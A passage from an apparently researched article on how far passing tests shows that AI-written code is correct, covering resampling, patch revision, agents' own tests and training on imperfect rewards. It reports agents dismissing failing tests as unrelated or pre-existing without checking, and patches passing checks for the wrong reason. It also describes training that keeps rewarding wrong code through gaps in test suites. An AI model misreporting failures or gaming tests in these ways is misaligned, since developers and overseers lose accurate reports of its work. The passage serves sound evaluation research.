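Generated tests are not independent either. If they are so correlated that any number of them gives no more information than five independent tests, as in the earlier example of Ma and colleagues' formula, code that passes them all could still have a failure rate as high as 45%.

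The rule also requires that nobody has adjusted the program to fit the tests. A coding agent often runs its tests and edits the code until they all pass. Passing those tests is then much weaker evidence of correctness than passing new ones.

### How the share of correct code changes the meaning of a pass

Even with good estimates of a suite's two error rates, a pass means different things for different batches of code. Take a suite that passes 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and run it on 1,000 candidates:

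| Correct before testing | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| 50% | 475 | 100 | 83% |
| 20% | 190 | 160 | 54% |

In general, if a share *p* of the candidates is correct and the suite passes a share *c* of correct programs and a share *w* of wrong ones, the probability that a passing program is correct is

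*cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by *c*/*w*, here 4.75. Odds of 4 to 1 become 19 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 16, which is barely better than even.

Reducing false acceptance improves the reliability of a pass much more than reducing false rejection does. When 20% of candidates are correct, lowering *w*, the share of wrong programs that pass, from 20% to 5% raises the share of passing programs that are correct from 54% to 83%. Raising *c*, the share of correct programs that pass, from 95% to 100% raises it only to 56%. False rejection has more effect on the reliability of a failure. When 80% of candidates are correct, with *c* at 95% and *w* at 20%, one in five of the programs that fail is correct.

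Passing a second suite with the same error rates would raise the 54% to 85% if the two suites' errors were independent. If both suites erred on the same programs, the figure would stay at 54%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that eight models judging answers to math problems often accepted the same wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so acceptance became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Extra judgments did help on a set of hard science questions.

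### Drawing programs until one passes

A developer with a cheap model and a test suite might keep generating programs until one passes. Suppose that 20% of the programs are correct, the suite has the same error rates as before, and each program is generated independently. Each attempt then has a 19% chance of producing a correct program that passes, a 16% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, and a 65% chance of producing one that fails. Because the developer discards the failures, the first program to pass has a 19/(19 + 16), or 54%, chance of being correct, no matter how many attempts it took.

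More draws make it likelier that something passes, but they don't make the passing program any likelier to be correct. Iyengar gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most *N* draws. If *s* is the chance that a single draw passes, here 35%, it is

(*cp*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

| Maximum draws | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program | Nothing passes |
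|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| 2 | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| 5 | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| 10 | 54% | 45% | 1% |

Ten sampled programs have an 89% chance of including at least one correct program. Choosing the first one that passes the suite gives a correct result only 54% of the time, because a wrong program often passes first.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first analyzed this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each of several models. They checked the programs with the benchmarks' original tests, then used the larger EvalPlus suites to determine which of the passing programs were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

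Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues also assumed that the original tests never reject correct code. Generated tests sometimes reject correct code, as the previous sections showed, so the ceiling would be different with them.

### Why a late pass is worth less

Because tasks differ in difficulty, a pass after many failures is weaker evidence of correctness than a pass on the first attempt. Suppose that half the tasks are easy for the model, with 80% of its programs correct, and half are hard, with 20% correct. If the first program passes, it has an 83% chance of being correct. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has a 71% chance. After five failures, the task is almost certainly a hard one, and a program that passes on the sixth attempt has only a 55% chance of being correct.

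Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, and wrong programs made up a larger share of the passes on the remaining tasks. That share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

When a wrong program does harm, it can be better to stop retrying early. If using a wrong program does *C* times as much harm as using a correct one does good, a passing program is worth using only if its chance of being correct exceeds *C*/(1 + *C*). When *C* is 4, this threshold is 80%. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a program that passes on the first attempt meets the threshold but one that passes on the second doesn't, so the best policy is to try once.

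Stroebl and colleagues found that with a penalty of 4 for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, even if generating programs was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

### Stronger models and subtler mistakes

The share of passing programs that are wrong and the share of wrong programs that pass can move in opposite directions. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, using 17 models on HumanEval and averaging over tasks. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which was lower for stronger models.

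Both results can hold because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose 10% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's are correct, and the tests pass every correct one. With Iyengar's two rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. A passing program from the stronger model is still more likely to be correct, but the same tests catch a smaller share of its wrong programs, presumably because the mistakes are subtler. A team that switches to a stronger model therefore can't assume its suite will catch the same share of wrong code as before.

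The ceiling applies when a check only passes or fails each program and any passing program is accepted. Scoring the programs as well and choosing the one with the highest score can do better. Iyengar tried this with patches for SWE-bench Verified, using a model that reads a patch and estimates the probability that it is correct. With two or more patches to choose from, picking the highest-scoring one beat every fixed cutoff Iyengar tried.

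Rejecting a correct patch does the most harm when there are no other candidates. With one patch per issue, submitting every patch resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only the patches that the model rated at least 50% likely to be correct resolved 25.1%, because it rated some correct patches lower than that. Strict checks become more useful as the number of candidates grows.

### Revising a patch until it passes

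Coding agents usually revise one program instead of sampling a new one each time. The ceiling doesn't strictly apply to them, because a failed test could provide information that improves the next version. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) found that revising after failed tests helped much less than the passing tests suggested.

One study used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One system wrote a patch for each issue, and another wrote a test from the issue's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the patches passed the generated test before any revision, but 50 of those (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The other 220 patches went through up to 15 rounds of revision, in which the model could change the code or the test. This produced 22 more passing patches, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 13 of the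 22 patches that passed after revision failed the hidden tests.

Claude's net gain was five correct patches rather than eight. One of the eight successful patches had been correct before revision, and revision broke two other correct patches.

Ahmed and colleagues call this test overfitting, and the model may partly be fitting its patch to one narrow test. But the problem remained when the test was withheld from Claude, which was told only whether its patch passed. Of the 18 patches that then passed, 13 failed the hidden tests. Selection probably explains much of the result. The first patch and the first test disagreed on these tasks, so the tasks were more likely to be hard or to have a bad test, and a pass that came only after that disagreement deserves less trust. Some of the hidden tests also reject correct patches, so the true failure rate is probably somewhat lower. Both models in the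 study are also now old.

A patch can pass the official test for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Django issue in which calling `flush()` on an output object did nothing, although it should have forced waiting text to appear at once. Qwen3-Coder-30B made every write flush the output but left `flush()` itself doing nothing. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and checks that a flush happened at some point. The patch passes because its writes trigger a flush. It also crashes on output objects that can write but not flush, which worked before the patch.

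### How little an agent's own tests reveal

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' own tests predict correct work. The benchmark has 73 tasks in four programming languages. In each task, an agent must build a feature and then extend it over 2 to 10 stages. Ten agents attempted the tasks. Hidden tests checked every stage, and the agents were not shown the results.

Agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Of the stages where the agent's last test run failed, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests.

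These numbers imply that the agents' tests ended in a pass for about 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the wrong ones. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a stage is correct by only 1.1 under the earlier formula, compared with 4.75 for the suite in the example.

Wang and colleagues examined stages where the agent's checks covered every listed requirement and passed, but the hidden tests still failed. In a sample of 60, they traced the first failed expectation to its source. The written specifications stated it outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14, so vague requirements don't explain these failures well. The agents had either tested the right behavior with the wrong expected result or missed a case.

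Agents also tended to ignore failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It first checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

Asking agents for more tests doesn't seem to help much. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* compared six models on SWE-bench Verified and found that each model wrote tests about as often for the tasks it solved as for those it didn't. In a controlled experiment, changing the prompts of four agents so that they wrote more or fewer tests didn't significantly affect how many issues they resolved. The agents used their tests more often to print values and see what the code was doing than to assert what the result should be.

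Running more tests after the first pass often doesn't change the patch either. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified and scored the patch at each step with the hidden tests. After Qwen3.6-27B first saw the project's tests pass, it ran 18 more commands on average, and in 80% to 87% of these runs it then submitted the patch it already had. In one setup, the extra commands accounted for 42% of the runs' total cost. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changes made after a pass broke more patches than they repaired.

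In a repeat of the experiment, stopping once the same patch had passed twice cut the cost by 23%. The success rate fell by 1 percentage point, but the sample was too small to rule out a larger drop.

### Mistakes that later work builds on

A wrong pass can do more damage when later work depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta, whose reviewers were right only 53% of the time, also gave ten agents chains of 20 requests. Each of the 280 chains came from the history of a real Python project. The agent started a new conversation for each request, worked on the code as it stood after the earlier requests, and never learned whether its work had passed the hidden tests.

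The agents completed about 95% of individual requests but, on average, only 51% of the 20-request chains. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, 36% of chains would have no mistakes. The actual figure was 39%. In the other completed chains, the agent made a mistake but corrected it by the end.

Agents did nearly as well on their own earlier code as on the developers' code, provided that the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, so the general quality of agent-written code was not the main problem. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on the next request 96.5% of the time when no earlier request was failing and 78.1% of the time when three or more were. Some of that gap arises because hard requests cluster in the same places. But when Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on both kinds of code, the failure rate was still 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the developers'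 code than on the broken code.

*FEATUREARC* shows that whether the previous stage had succeeded predicted the next stage's result on the hidden tests far better than the agent's own latest test result did. After a failed stage, 22.6% of the next stages passed the hidden tests, and the figure was only 24.5% among those that ended with the agent's own tests passing. After a successful stage, the figures were 70.2% and 71.3%.

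### What one outside message changed

Whenever a request failed the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta then sent the agent one message saying only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair the work. The average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models and was statistically significant for seven of them.

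The message helped agents find mistakes they would otherwise have left alone. Depending on the model, agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests by the next request without the message, and 28% to 60% with it. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help.

The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points. This fits the earlier evidence that models sometimes damage working code while fixing something else.

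Telling GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling them three times only that verification had failed. After eight rounds of the less specific message, more than 40% of the missed errors remained.

False alarms did little harm unless they were frequent. Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected some correct work by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting one in two cancelled most of the benefit of the feedback. An imperfect check could therefore be useful to an agent, as long as it catches mistakes that the agent's own tests miss. The hidden tests were unusually good at this, and few developers have tests like them for new work.

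### Training on imperfect tests

When test results serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the model often writes a group of programs for the same task, and each program gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the programs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what happens when the rewards are wrong at known rates. A correct program earns an average reward of *c*, the share of correct code that passes, and a wrong program earns *w*. The direction of learning therefore depends on

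*J* = *c* − *w*.

If *J* is positive, correct programs receive more reward on average than wrong ones and should become more common. If it is zero, the average rewards are equal, so training has no signal to favor correct programs. If it is negative, wrong programs come to dominate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, also identifies *J* as the factor that scales the training signal.

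Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python while randomly corrupting its rewards. The model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that false acceptance slows learning without lowering the final accuracy, as long as *J* stays above zero and the model sometimes writes a correct program.

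This result is much more hopeful than the one for drawing programs until one passes. If 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones pass, *J* is 0.75, so training should work even if most of the programs are wrong at first. Training averages over many rewards, so occasional mistakes have little effect, while a search stops at the first program that passes.

But random mistakes are a poor model of a weak test suite. A suite without [1, 1, 1] or a similar list passes the wrong duplicate counter every time, so that program gets the same reward as a correct one, however long training continues. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), another experiment on code with controlled error rates, found that training tolerates random errors of up to 15% with little loss. However, it redrew the errors each time the model attempted a task, and it notes that this does not represent persistent blind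 spots.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the errors of a real test suite instead. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks in two separate runs that differed only in the tests used to compute rewards. One run used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task.

The weak tests inflated the training rewards by 8.4 percentage points. Yet on held-out tasks, the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely according to the statistical analysis. Results were similar for two other small models.

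Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The share of falsely accepted programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests. This makes sense if the model also regularly writes correct programs, because a wrong program that always passes then has no advantage over them.

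To find tasks with weak tests before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This took little compute, and the tasks with high counts were mostly the ones on which training later rewarded wrong code.

The models in this experiment were small and trained for only 400 steps, so the result may not hold for a strong model that trains for much longer and has more opportunity to exploit a gap. Zhang also describes an earlier arithmetic experiment in which systematically accepting wrong answers did far more damage than random errors and sometimes made performance collapse. The damage depended on which wrong answers were rewarded, and the overall error rate did not predict it.
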